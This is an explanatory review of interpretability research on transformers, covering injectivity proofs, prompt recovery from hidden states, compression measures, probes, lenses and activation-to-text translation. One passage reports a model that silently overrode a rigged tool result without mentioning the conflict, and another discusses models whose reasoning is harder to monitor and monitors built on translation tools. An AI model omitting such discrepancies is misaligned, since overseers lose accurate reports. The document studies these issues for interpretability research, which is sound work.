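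*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer. At a given layer, either every setting of the weights gives some pair of prompts the same state, or almost no setting does. In the Mary example, the state at "to" would distinguish all four versions of the prompt, including the order of the names, which isn't needed for the answer.

One exception is that if two tokens have identical starting vectors, the model can't distinguish prompts that differ only in those tokens. The proof also doesn't cover activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU, although Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all of them use real-analytic functions. More generally, computers store numbers with limited precision, so real weights lie on a grid and the argument about volume doesn't strictly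 apply. Von Strauss adds that the guarantee may fail if training clips weights or gradients, or uses low-precision updates. Because the theorem describes an idealised network, only tests can show how closely real networks match it.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues tested six language models on 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and Python code. They counted two prompts as colliding if their last-token states were within a distance of 0.000001. None of the about five billion pairs collided at any layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two last-token states was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 after the last layer. The researchers then added every possible next token to each of the ten closest prompts and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

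In another test, they placed 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the words "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" whichever passage comes first, yet no two final states were the same. The final state therefore contains information that isn't needed to predict the next word.

These searches cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts. In Gemma 3 1B, single-token prompts alone form over 34 billion pairs. The searches are useful because they check real networks with limited precision, which the proof does not.

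Rounding causes collisions only in some cases. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits and found no collisions. Von Strauss instead rounded the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models, and found no collisions at 8 bits but some at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Rounding activations merges nearby states directly, whereas a model with rounded weights can still compute finely graded activations.

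Von Strauss also proves how much disturbance a set of states can tolerate. If m is the smallest distance between any two of them, they all stay distinct as long as no state moves by m/2 or more. Rounding each of a state's d numbers to a multiple of δ moves the state by at most √d × δ/2, so it is safe whenever

δ < m/√d

Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer. Given the distances above, rounding the final layer's numbers in steps finer than about 0.0097 would keep all 100,000 prompts distinct. After the first layer, the steps would have to be finer than about 0.000016 to guarantee this.

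The distances between prompts' activations are larger in later layers, but activations also grow longer with depth. When von Strauss corrected for this, the distances stayed roughly stable, so the uncorrected increase doesn't show that later layers separate prompts better.

### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues used injectivity to build an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from the activations at one layer. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the first activation depends only on the first token. SIPIT runs the model on candidate first tokens until one reproduces that activation, then keeps that token and finds each later one in the same way. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V takes at most T × V trials, whereas testing every prompt of that length could take Vᵀ.

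On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 small, in 28 seconds on average. It uses gradients to choose which candidate tokens to try first. Trying them in random order also worked but took more than an hour. SIPIT also recovered shorter prompts perfectly from 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

However, SIPIT needs the activations at all positions. This makes the task much easier, because at each step it has already recovered the earlier tokens and has to identify only one more. The theorem implies that the last state alone determines the whole prompt, but the researchers leave efficient recovery from that state to future work.

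Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different gradient-based search on GPT-2's last layer. The search recovered content words almost perfectly, and most of its failures were common function words. Both teams conclude that hidden states are as sensitive as the text itself, which matters to any company that stores or transmits them.

### Measuring compression with soft entropy

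An MP3 file omits frequencies that people usually can't hear. Conklin and colleagues argue that language models similarly learn to keep only the information that helps them predict text. To test this, they place models on the information plane, where X is the preceding text, Y is the text that follows and Z is the activations. Binning every neuron would take too much memory in a large model, so they use an estimate called soft entropy:

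1. Scale each activation to length one, so that only its direction matters.
2. Draw 100 random directions and compute the cosine of the angle between the activation and each of them.
3. Apply a softmax, which turns the 100 cosines into positive weights that add up to one. Closer directions get larger weights.
4. Average the weights over all tokens in the sample.
5. Compute the entropy of the averaged weights and divide it by log 100, which puts it between 0 and 1. Then average over the layers.

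To estimate information about the input, they repeat this for the activations that belong to each input x, such as all occurrences of "store", and subtract the result:

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z|X = x)

A small example has one layer, two reference directions and two equally common words, "Mary" and "store". If "Mary" always gives the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and "store" always gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average weights are 0.5 and 0.5, which have an entropy of 1 bit. The weights for each word alone have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the measured information is the difference, 0.53 bits.

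Conklin and colleagues call I(X;Z) complexity and I(Y;Z) expressivity. They measure optimality as expressivity divided by complexity, and treat a model with a value of 1 as lying on the bound for optimal compression.

### What happens during training

Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of web text through published copies of the OLMo2 language models, saved throughout training. In the models with 7 and 32 billion weights, information about the following text increased in a first phase. In a second phase, which lasted for most of training, information about the input slowly fell and the models moved towards the bound. The 7-billion-weight model switched phases roughly when its prediction error began to level off. The 1-billion-weight model also went through the first phase, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound.

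The researchers suggest that a model must be a certain size to compress complex data. Their results for the Pythia family complicate this, because the model with 1.4 billion weights compressed late in training while the one with 6.9 billion was still expanding. They think the larger model had seen too little text for its size.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) provides a partly independent check. It measures how activations spread over different directions, and finds a short warm-up, then an expansion, then a contraction in both OLMo2 and Pythia. But it suggests that more expansions and contractions may follow late in training, as in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, so two phases may be too few.

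Across 47 finished models from six families, Conklin and colleagues compared their measures with average performance on six benchmarks.

| Measure | Rank correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information is how much information the activations contain about which of two replies human raters preferred. The correlation for expressivity was not statistically significant. Optimality also did not predict how well models follow precise instructions (0.07), while preference information predicted this somewhat better (0.39).

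These correlations don't show that compression improves performance, since better training data could cause both. Models in the same family also share much of their design, so 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent ones would. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution in its study of effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions used by the matrix that produces a model's logits. Models with higher rank generally had lower error, but many poor models also had high rank. The strongest correlation in the table may arise simply because the preferred replies were often also more relevant or more correct, as Conklin and colleagues acknowledge.

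### The case for explaining whole models

Conklin and colleagues argue that researchers should interpret a model as a whole instead of studying single circuits or attention heads, because complex distributed systems are hard to understand from their parts. This is persuasive for comparisons between models, since researchers could not have learned from a list of heads that better models tend to have lower complexity. But a model's optimality doesn't explain why it continues a sentence with "Mary", so this approach doesn't replace circuit explanations.

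The whole-model figure doesn't explain information flow either, because averaging over layers hides where information appears and disappears. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a related entropy at each layer and finds that it falls towards the middle of the network and rises again towards the output. Activations separate cleanly by meaning only after the rise has begun. Researchers could also use soft entropy to study these changes, since it gives a value for each layer before averaging.

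A second difficulty is that X is much less than the whole input. Most long passages occur only once, so nobody can estimate the entropy of each one's activations. Conklin and colleagues therefore use only the current token or a sequence of two, three or four tokens ending with it. For complexity, expressivity and optimality, the table uses the current token alone.

A fall in complexity therefore need not mean that the model has lost information about its input. If the activation at "to" were the same in every sentence, it would reveal the current token very clearly. If attention heads add the names from each sentence, the activations at "to" spread out, H(Z|X = "to") rises, and the measured information about the current token can fall. The estimate would then show compression even though the model had gained information about the prompt. The results are consistent with this, since in better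 models a smaller share of the information is about the current token and a larger share is about short sequences. This may not be the whole explanation, because the estimates for sequences also fall during training, though information from still earlier words could lower those estimates in the same way.

The bound is also a simplification. Conklin and colleagues couldn't compute the true information bottleneck bound for vocabularies above about 50,000 tokens, so they use the line where complexity equals expressivity. They derive this line from the data processing inequality, which implies that activations can't contain more information about the following text than about the input X. This holds only if X includes everything the activations depend on. When X is just the current token, the activations can also contain information from earlier words, so a model could cross the line. Some of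 the four-token estimates cross it, which the researchers attribute to sparse data. Optimality is therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging how close any of them is to a theoretical limit.

### How both results can hold

The proof concerns exact activations, whereas soft entropy describes them at a chosen resolution. In effect, soft entropy replaces each activation with one of 100 directions, picked at random according to the softmax weights. That choice can convey at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A token drawn uniformly at random from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 carries about 17 bits, and a whole prompt can carry far more. For the current token in a finished model, Conklin and colleagues report a complexity of at most 0.15 on their scale, which is about one bit.

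If training changes the weights in the two-word example to 0.6 and 0.4 for "Mary" and 0.4 and 0.6 for "store", the measured information falls from 0.53 to 0.03 bits, which counts as compression by that measure. But the mapping from words to activations is still injective: the two activations differ, so anyone who knew them exactly could always tell the words apart.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that their theorem challenges the information bottleneck account, because a network that preserves everything can't learn purely by discarding information layer by layer. They are right about exact information, but the theorem doesn't rule out the clustering that Geiger calls geometric compression, and their own measurements in GPT-2 small show something similar. They added 1,000 different tokens to each of 100 prompts. The resulting states occupied about 21 dimensions after the first layer and 16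 after the last, while the smallest distance between them rose from 1.9 to 4.6.

### How much a decoder can recover

Another approach is to train a decoder to reconstruct the input and measure how well it does. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for nine image networks. At each layer, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct small patches of the layer's input from the numbers the layer computes for them. Their score, R², is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers.

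Counting only layers that look at more than one position at a time, seven of the nine networks started with an R² close to 1.0 and ended with one of 0.1 to 0.4. In MobileNetV2 the score fell only to 0.66, and EfficientNet-B0 ended at 0.79. Depth was not the most consistent predictor. A layer's recoverability depended more on its effective compression, the number of directions needed to capture 98% of the variation in its input, divided by the number of outputs it has for each patch. Four layers of ResNet50 with identical dimensions show the pattern:

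| Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|
| 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 7.6 | 0.38 |

To find out how much of this was due to training, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's weights with random ones. R² changed little on average. With trained weights it was between 0.10 lower and 0.04 higher than with random ones, and it was lower in 10 of 13 networks. Much of the loss therefore comes from a layer's shape and the variety of its inputs, not from learning to discard details. The scores are also lower bounds, since larger decoders recovered more wherever a layer had fewer outputs than it needed. Because patches overlap, other outputs may retain what one output loses.

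In language models, the hardest version of the task is to recover a passage from a single last-token state. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, trained a small adapter to convert such a state into input for a second language model, which then generated a reconstruction of the passage. This method recovered roughly half the words in 16-token extracts from Wikipedia. In Llama 3.1 8B, recovery was best around layers 10 to 15 of 32. Sentence structure was recovered best at layer 10 and names at layer 15, while the topic was about equally recoverable from layer 10 to layer 20.

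The word-overlap score fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token passages, though the reconstructions preserved the topic better than the wording. In one reconstruction, a list of films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards became a list for the 80th. When the researchers paired states with unrelated passages during training, performance fell sharply, so the second model wasn't just generating plausible text.

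Badger (2026) used stricter scoring in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, counting a token only if it appeared in the right position. A trained decoder, given the final layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, recovered 34.8% of tokens in 16-token passages, 11.2% in 64-token passages and 5.3% in 512-token passages.

A single vector can hold much more. Badger also trained autoencoders, networks that learn only to reproduce their input, and they recovered 95.4% to 99.6% of the tokens in 256-token passages from one vector. Training a small transformer to predict the next token barely improved recovery. At 512 tokens, the decoder recovered 5.0% of tokens from the trained transformer and 4.7% from one with random weights. Next-token training does little to make a model store its whole input in a form that is easy to decode.

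Badger accepts that practically every model gives distinct outputs for the inputs in a finite dataset, so its conclusion that language models retain little of their input does not directly contradict the theorem. Its low scores concern whether someone can find a way to recover the input with limited computation, about 24 hours on one H100 chip.

### What "lost" can mean

In the strictest sense, a layer loses the order of the names in the Mary prompt only if both orders give exactly the same activations at every position. Transformers almost never lose information in this way, so exact mutual information is nearly useless for tracing how information moves through them. It would show that the last token's activations contain the order of the names, and every other detail of the prompt, in every layer.

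A layer can also lose information at a certain resolution, when the remaining difference between two inputs' activations is too small to detect after rounding or noise. This loss happens in the network itself if the network rounds its activations. If it instead results from a researcher's choice of bins or of the 100 random directions, any claim of loss should state that choice, because the loss is then a product of the measurement.

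Finally, information can be lost in the sense that a particular decoder can't recover it. A failed reconstruction shows only that the decoder couldn't recover the input with its training data and computing budget. Nikolaou and colleagues make the same point about probes, arguing that the information is still there when a probe fails.

In a flow explanation, the relevant decoder is the rest of the network. If Mythos 5 is a standard transformer, the facts about the maintainer added in the July 2026 replays almost certainly changed its final state, so in the exact sense the information reached that state. It is still unknown whether it arrived in a form that later components could use. Those components can perform only certain operations, so a suitable measure has to limit the operations available to the decoder.

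## Information that a simple reader can extract

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) builds a limit on the reader's computing power into the definition of information. It starts with the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, the encrypted text carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because an opponent with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But it carries almost none for anyone with an ordinary computer.

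Let Y be a property of the input, such as which name is the right answer, and let T be a layer's activations. A reader is a function that takes T and gives a probability to each possible value of Y. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.15 bits for 0.9. V is a class of readers, for example all linear classifiers. H_V(Y|T) is the lowest average loss that readers in V can approach, and H_V(Y) is the lowest they can approach without seeing T. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

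I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions, it is R² multiplied by the variance of Y, so the scores that Spiridonov and colleagues computed for image networks were already a form of usable information. Unlike mutual information, usable information can change when the two variables are swapped. For example, a fast reader can compute the output of some functions used in cryptography from the input but, as far as anyone knows, can't recover the input from the output.

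### Two bits and their parity

Let a and b be independent coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and let Y be a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One layer holds the pair (a, b), which determines Y, so the mutual information between the layer and Y is 1 bit.

A linear reader computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and gives Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Write s₀₀, s₀₁, s₁₀ and s₁₁ for its scores on the four possible pairs. Because the score is linear,

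s₀₀ + s₁₁ = s₀₁ + s₁₀

For the pairs 00 and 11, Y is 0 and the loss is log₂(1 + eˢ). For 01 and 10, Y is 1 and the loss is log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ). The average loss is the average of log₂(1 + eᶻ) over four values of z, s₀₀, s₁₁, −s₀₁ and −s₁₀, which add up to zero. The curve log₂(1 + eᶻ) bends upwards, so its average over these values is never lower than its value at their average, z = 0, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A reader that ignores the layer and always answers 50% has a loss of 1 bit, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

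Now suppose the next layer keeps a and b and adds their product, ab, which a single ReLU neuron can compute as max(0, a + b − 1). XOR has become a weighted sum, a + b − 2ab, and a linear reader can use the score

s = k(2a + 2b − 4ab − 1)

This equals k when Y is 1 and −k when Y is 0, so the loss is log₂(1 + e⁻ᵏ) for every pair. The loss falls from 0.45 bits at k = 1 to 0.01 bits at k = 5, and approaches zero as k grows.

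| Layer | Mutual information with Y | Usable by a linear reader |
|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| (a, b, ab) | 1 bit | 1 bit, in the limit |

This rise is consistent with the data processing inequality, which applies to a reader that can compute any function. Such a reader can work out from the first layer anything it could work out from the second, because it can compute the second layer itself. A linear reader can't do that, since multiplying a by b is not a linear operation. Xu and colleagues regard the rise as an advantage of their measure, because people train networks to make labels easier to predict.

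The figure of 0 bits depends on which readers V contains. A linear reader can get three of the four pairs right by answering 1 whenever a + b is at least 1. But if its scores are −t for 00 and t for 01 and 10, its score for 11 must be 3t, so its most confident answer is its only wrong one. If V included readers that apply the threshold and then choose their probabilities, the same layer would hold about 0.31 bits.

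Limiting the readers also makes measurement easier. Goldfeld and colleagues needed a very large number of samples to estimate mutual information even in a tiny network. For linear readers that predict a number, Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size and depends on the vectors' magnitude but not their number of entries. If no vector has a magnitude above 1 and the reader's weights are similarly bounded, the estimate from a million samples is within about 0.06 bits of the true value with at least 98% probability.

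*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also defines a conditional version of the measure, which gives the information about Y that a reader can get from one variable beyond what it gets from another. Researchers could use this to study flow, for example by measuring what a class of readers can learn about the giver in the Mary prompt from layer 10 that the same class could not already get from layer 9.

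### When the probe does the work

Researchers estimate usable information with probes. A probe's average loss on new inputs estimates H_V(Y|T), and the type of probe determines V. A probe with a hidden layer could compute ab and would find 1 bit about the parity in both layers, so comparing the two results would not show what the network did between them.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check how much a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they build a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "store" might always be a 7. A probe can do well on these labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels would be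 weaker evidence about the network than one with 95% and 70%. Selectivity and accuracy can rank layers differently. In ELMo, an early language model, Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested in 2020 that researchers should count the effort of learning a probe along with its accuracy. Their measure, description length, is the total number of bits needed to send a list of labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the first batch of labels in full, both sides train the same probe on that batch, and the probe's predictions shorten the message for the next batch.

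Suppose a message encodes 1,000 labels, each with two equally likely values. If a probe trained on 100 examples gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the message is about 100 + 900 × 0.152 = 237 bits long. If the probe needs 500 examples to reach the same accuracy, the message is about 500 + 500 × 0.152 = 576 bits long. The probes end up equally accurate, but the property is much easier to extract in the first case. Random labels produce a long message because the probe has to learn them word by word.

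The same year, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected to the preference for simple probes. If the aim is to find out how much information about grammar the activations contain, any probe gives an underestimate, and the most accurate one, however complex, gives the closest estimate. But the answer is then trivial, because by the data processing inequality, activations can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. If the network is injective, they contain exactly as much.

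This objection is correct about mutual information, so a successful probe can't show that a network has added information about grammar to its input. Usable information avoids the objection by defining "easy to extract", but someone has to choose V, and the result holds only for that choice.

Linear readers are a natural choice for a flow explanation because, apart from rescaling, attention heads and the first step of a feed-forward block read the residual stream through linear maps. A component could therefore directly pick up what a linear probe can find. But the blocks also have nonlinear steps. In the parity example, the neuron that computes ab uses a and b at a point where a linear reader gets no information about their parity. A poor probe score therefore doesn't prove that the network can't use the information.

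### Reading a prediction from each layer

A probe needs labelled examples of one property. A lens instead reads out the next word that the network seems to be heading for. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the vector from an intermediate layer and applies the network's final rescaling and conversion to logits, as if the remaining layers did not exist. The result can be a poor guide to the final prediction, so later researchers added a correction. In the notation of Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, simplified a little, a lens computes

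Q = softmax(W · rescale(Lh + b))

Here h is the layer's vector and W is the matrix the network uses to produce logits. The logit lens leaves h unchanged. The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) learns a matrix L and a vector b for each layer to bring Q as close as possible to the network's final probabilities, P.

Researchers measure the remaining distance between Q and P with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra average loss from predicting the network's output with Q instead of P. It is zero if the two agree exactly. In terms of usable information, Y is the network's own next word, V contains every reader of the form above, and the KL divergence of the best lens is the information about Y that these readers can't yet extract at that layer.

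If h has d numbers, a tuned lens needs d² + d weights, and a full set of lenses for a large model can rival the model in size. Pettyjohn and colleagues' system, OmniLens, starts with L as the identity, which changes nothing, and lets it learn only a correction of limited rank r. Each lens then needs 2dr + d weights. They compared several ranks with a full tuned lens on GPT-2 small:

| Lens | Matrix weights, relative to full lens | Average KL divergence | Same top word as full lens |
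|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 0.543 | 100% |
| r = 128 | 33.3% | 0.574 | 74.6% |
| r = 64 | 16.7% | 0.600 | 70.3% |
| r = 8 | 2.1% | 0.799 | 57.0% |

The figures are averages over twelve layers. At r = 64, the smaller lens chose the same top word as the full one 88.8% of the time in the last layer but only 56.7% in the first. Early layers had the highest KL divergence even with the full lens, so early readings are less reliable than late ones. Because the lenses were smaller, the researchers could fit 482 of them to a Llama model with 70 billion weights, reading the attention and feed-forward blocks as well as the residual stream.

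When Pettyjohn and colleagues cut a trained full lens down to rank 64, its KL divergence in the last layer rose by 54%, but a lens they trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full one. Quite different matrices can therefore give almost the same predictions, so the matrix L should not count as a description of the network.

Because a tuned lens learns to match the network's final output, it may also pick up early signs that an answer is likely and miss the intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens (Gurnee et al., 2026) instead uses the average effect that small changes in a layer's vector have on the output, which avoids this kind of training. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts a layer's activations into clusters, computes the effect separately for each cluster and learns which clusters to disregard. In preliminary tests,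 it more reliably revealed the intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning.

A lens is only a tool for observation, so someone who used one to decide where to intervene could pick the wrong place. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the components where a behaviour is most visible are not always the ones where an intervention changes it most.

### Reading an activation through similar inputs

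A lens is also limited to naming single tokens from the vocabulary. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) instead interprets an activation by examining the inputs that would produce similar activations. If all those inputs have John as their subject and nothing else in common, the activation encodes that the subject is John.

Requiring an exact match would defeat the purpose, since different prompts almost never give identical activations. Huang and colleagues therefore choose a distance D and a threshold ε, and look for every input x with

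D(f(x), z) ≤ ε

where z is the activation under study and f(x) is the activation that x produces at the same place. There are too many inputs to try them all, so a trained decoder proposes candidates and the researchers run each one through the original network to check its distance. A bad guess by the decoder can't get into the set. The decoder might miss a whole type of input, though, and the activation would then seem more specific than it is.

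One test of the method used a two-layer transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. In one example with three occurrences of "g", the activation before the first feed-forward block was about as close to those of some inputs with four occurrences as to those of inputs with three. After the block, only inputs with three remained within the distance threshold. An attention head then copied the count to the colon, mostly without the identity of the letter, so inputs with three occurrences of some other letter also came within the threshold there.

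Activation patching supported this account. Replacing the output of either head on the proposed path produced the whole effect on the answer, and replacing both had almost no further effect. For a small network, this is close to a complete flow explanation because it covers what the information is, where it goes and whether the answer depends on it.

The method's results also matched Wang and colleagues' findings on the Mary task. For one name mover head at the token "to", every input within the threshold ε had the same recipient, "Justin". But Huang and colleagues adjusted ε until the inputs had something coherent in common, which could make an activation look tidier than it is.

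### Readable but unused

The most serious objection to all these methods is that they may not be faithful to what the network does. The network may never use the information a reader can extract, and a probe's accuracy can't show whether any later component also extracts it.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested this in the language model BERT by deleting a property and letting the model carry on, a method they call amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, they replaced each activation h with

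h′ = h − (w·h)w

For example, if w is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then w·h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6), and the probe's score on h′ is zero. They then trained a new probe on the altered activations, removed its direction as well, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer find the property. Removing any directions does some damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

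Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing that property changed the model's word predictions. This is direct evidence against inferring that a model uses a property from a probe's ability to read it. The removal test is also imperfect, because a non-linear trace of the property can survive, and any other property that lies along the same directions is removed too.

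*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, August 2026) uses attribution graphs, which normally explain why a model favours a certain next token, to also explain a probe's score. The two explanations can differ when a model reads a toxic quotation inside a harassment report and continues with a harmless word such as "removed". The model may well have represented the toxicity internally, but a graph of the output need not include it.

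For each prompt, they compared the two graphs and removed the features that appeared in only one of them or in both. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the results for toxicity and truthfulness were:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Token changed | Truthfulness score | Token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
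| Only in the output's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, about 60% of the probe's score came from features whose removal never changed the next token. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe hardly changed even the probe's own score.

This result suggests that a probe can draw much of its signal from features that don't affect the model's next token. Palit and colleagues go further and describe a clean separation between the machinery for representing a concept and the machinery for producing the output, which seems too strong. Features that matter to both are in the shared set by definition, so the remaining features would be expected to affect mainly one. The shared features were also far from negligible, and the experiment measured effects only on the next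 token, whereas a representation of toxicity might affect the text several sentences later.

### Translating activations into text

Several groups now train language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. *LatentQA*, for instance, trains a decoder to answer open-ended questions about activations. This requires training examples with known or assumed correct answers.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid that requirement. One copy of the model under study, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to turn it back into the activation. Training improves both by making the reconstruction ĥ closer to the original, and the researchers report

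variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean‖²)

Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The systems for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8. The reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so both copies are first trained on summaries of the text that precedes each activation.

In one investigation, researchers required Claude Opus 4.6 to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The translated activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool returned a result and was drawing on that earlier answer. An attribution graph, which is a separate method, supported this hypothesis.

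Researchers can also test the translations by intervention. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the text for one activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and reconstructed an activation from each version of the text. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's own activation. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time.

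Individual statements are much less reliable. The texts often contained false claims about the prompt, and further training did not reduce the rate. For a passage on Korean historical records, one text named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could establish these patterns only for claims about the prompt, which anyone can check, not for claims about what the model believes.

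The old worry about powerful probes is more serious for a verbaliser, which starts out as capable as the model it describes. It could recover part of the prompt from an activation and draw a conclusion that the model never drew. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full prompt would probably do well on all five of their tests of whether the texts are informative. High scores therefore don't show whether an inference was the model's or the verbaliser's. Interventions such as the rabbit edit are better evidence, because they change what the model does.

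Despite these problems, translation has become more attractive as hopes of reverse-engineering whole networks have faded. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already turned from that goal to more practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In the December 2026 update on Anthropic's priorities, Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is progressing. Lindsey gives two examples of models whose written reasoning reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on translation tools, though the team does not yet consider them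 reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

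## Defining information flow along a single connection

Probes, lenses and translations describe what information a layer contains, but not which connections pass it on. Measuring the mutual information between a chosen piece of information, the message, and the signal on each connection may not identify those connections either, because it can be zero for every connection even when the whole message gets through.

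### A message split between two connections

Let the message M be a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and let Z be a second, independent toss. One connection carries Z, and another carries M XOR Z, the parity of the two tosses.

| M | Z | M XOR Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither the signal on the second connection nor Z gives any information about M on its own, so each has 0 bits of mutual information with M. But a component that receives both can apply XOR again to recover M, so together they carry 1 bit of information about M.

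Similarly, in the circuit for the Mary prompt, the position signal from the S-inhibition heads identifies the right name only when combined with the order of the names.

### Conditioning on other connections

Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, looked for a definition that handles such cases. They had the brain in mind, but their model covers any system of nodes that compute functions of their incoming signals and send the results on at the next time step. In a simple layered network, each time step corresponds to a layer. They required that if no connection carries information about M at one step, none can carry it later. Mutual information does not satisfy this requirement, because M reappears at the node that combines the two signals.

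Their solution uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much a signal A adds about M for someone who already knows B:

I(M;A|B) = H(M|B) − H(M|A,B)

Someone who knows only Z has 1 bit of uncertainty about M. Learning M XOR Z removes that uncertainty, so I(M; M XOR Z | Z) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The result depends on which other signals a researcher conditions on. Conditioning on one other signal is not always enough. If the system hides the message M with two coin tosses, Z₁ and Z₂, and sends Z₁, Z₂ and M XOR Z₁ XOR Z₂, nobody can recover M without all three signals. Conditioning on every other connection can also fail. If the system sends two copies of Z and two of M XOR Z, the remaining connections always determine M, so no single connection adds information about it.

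Venkatesh and colleagues therefore require only that some choice works. A connection E carries information about M if there is at least one set S of other connections at the same step, possibly empty, for which

I(M; X(E) | X(S)) > 0

where X(E) is the signal on E and X(S) stands for the signals on S. In the split-bit example, M XOR Z adds 1 bit for someone who knows Z, and Z adds 1 bit for someone who knows M XOR Z, so both connections carry information about M.

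Venkatesh and colleagues include Z even though a node could generate it at random without receiving anything about M. They do so because Z and M XOR Z have exactly the same statistical relation to M, so no measure based only on observation could include one and exclude the other. An intervention could distinguish them, since flipping M changes M XOR Z but not Z.

### What the path theorem guarantees

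Venkatesh and colleagues prove that if a node's output depends on M, a path leads to it from the nodes where M entered, and every connection on that path carries information about M. Suppose there were no such path. Then one could divide the system in two, with the input nodes on one side, the output node on the other, and no information about M on any connection from the first side to the second. The earliest nodes on the second side would receive no information about M, so their outputs would be independent of it. The same would hold at each later step up to the output node, which contradicts the assumption that its output depends on M.

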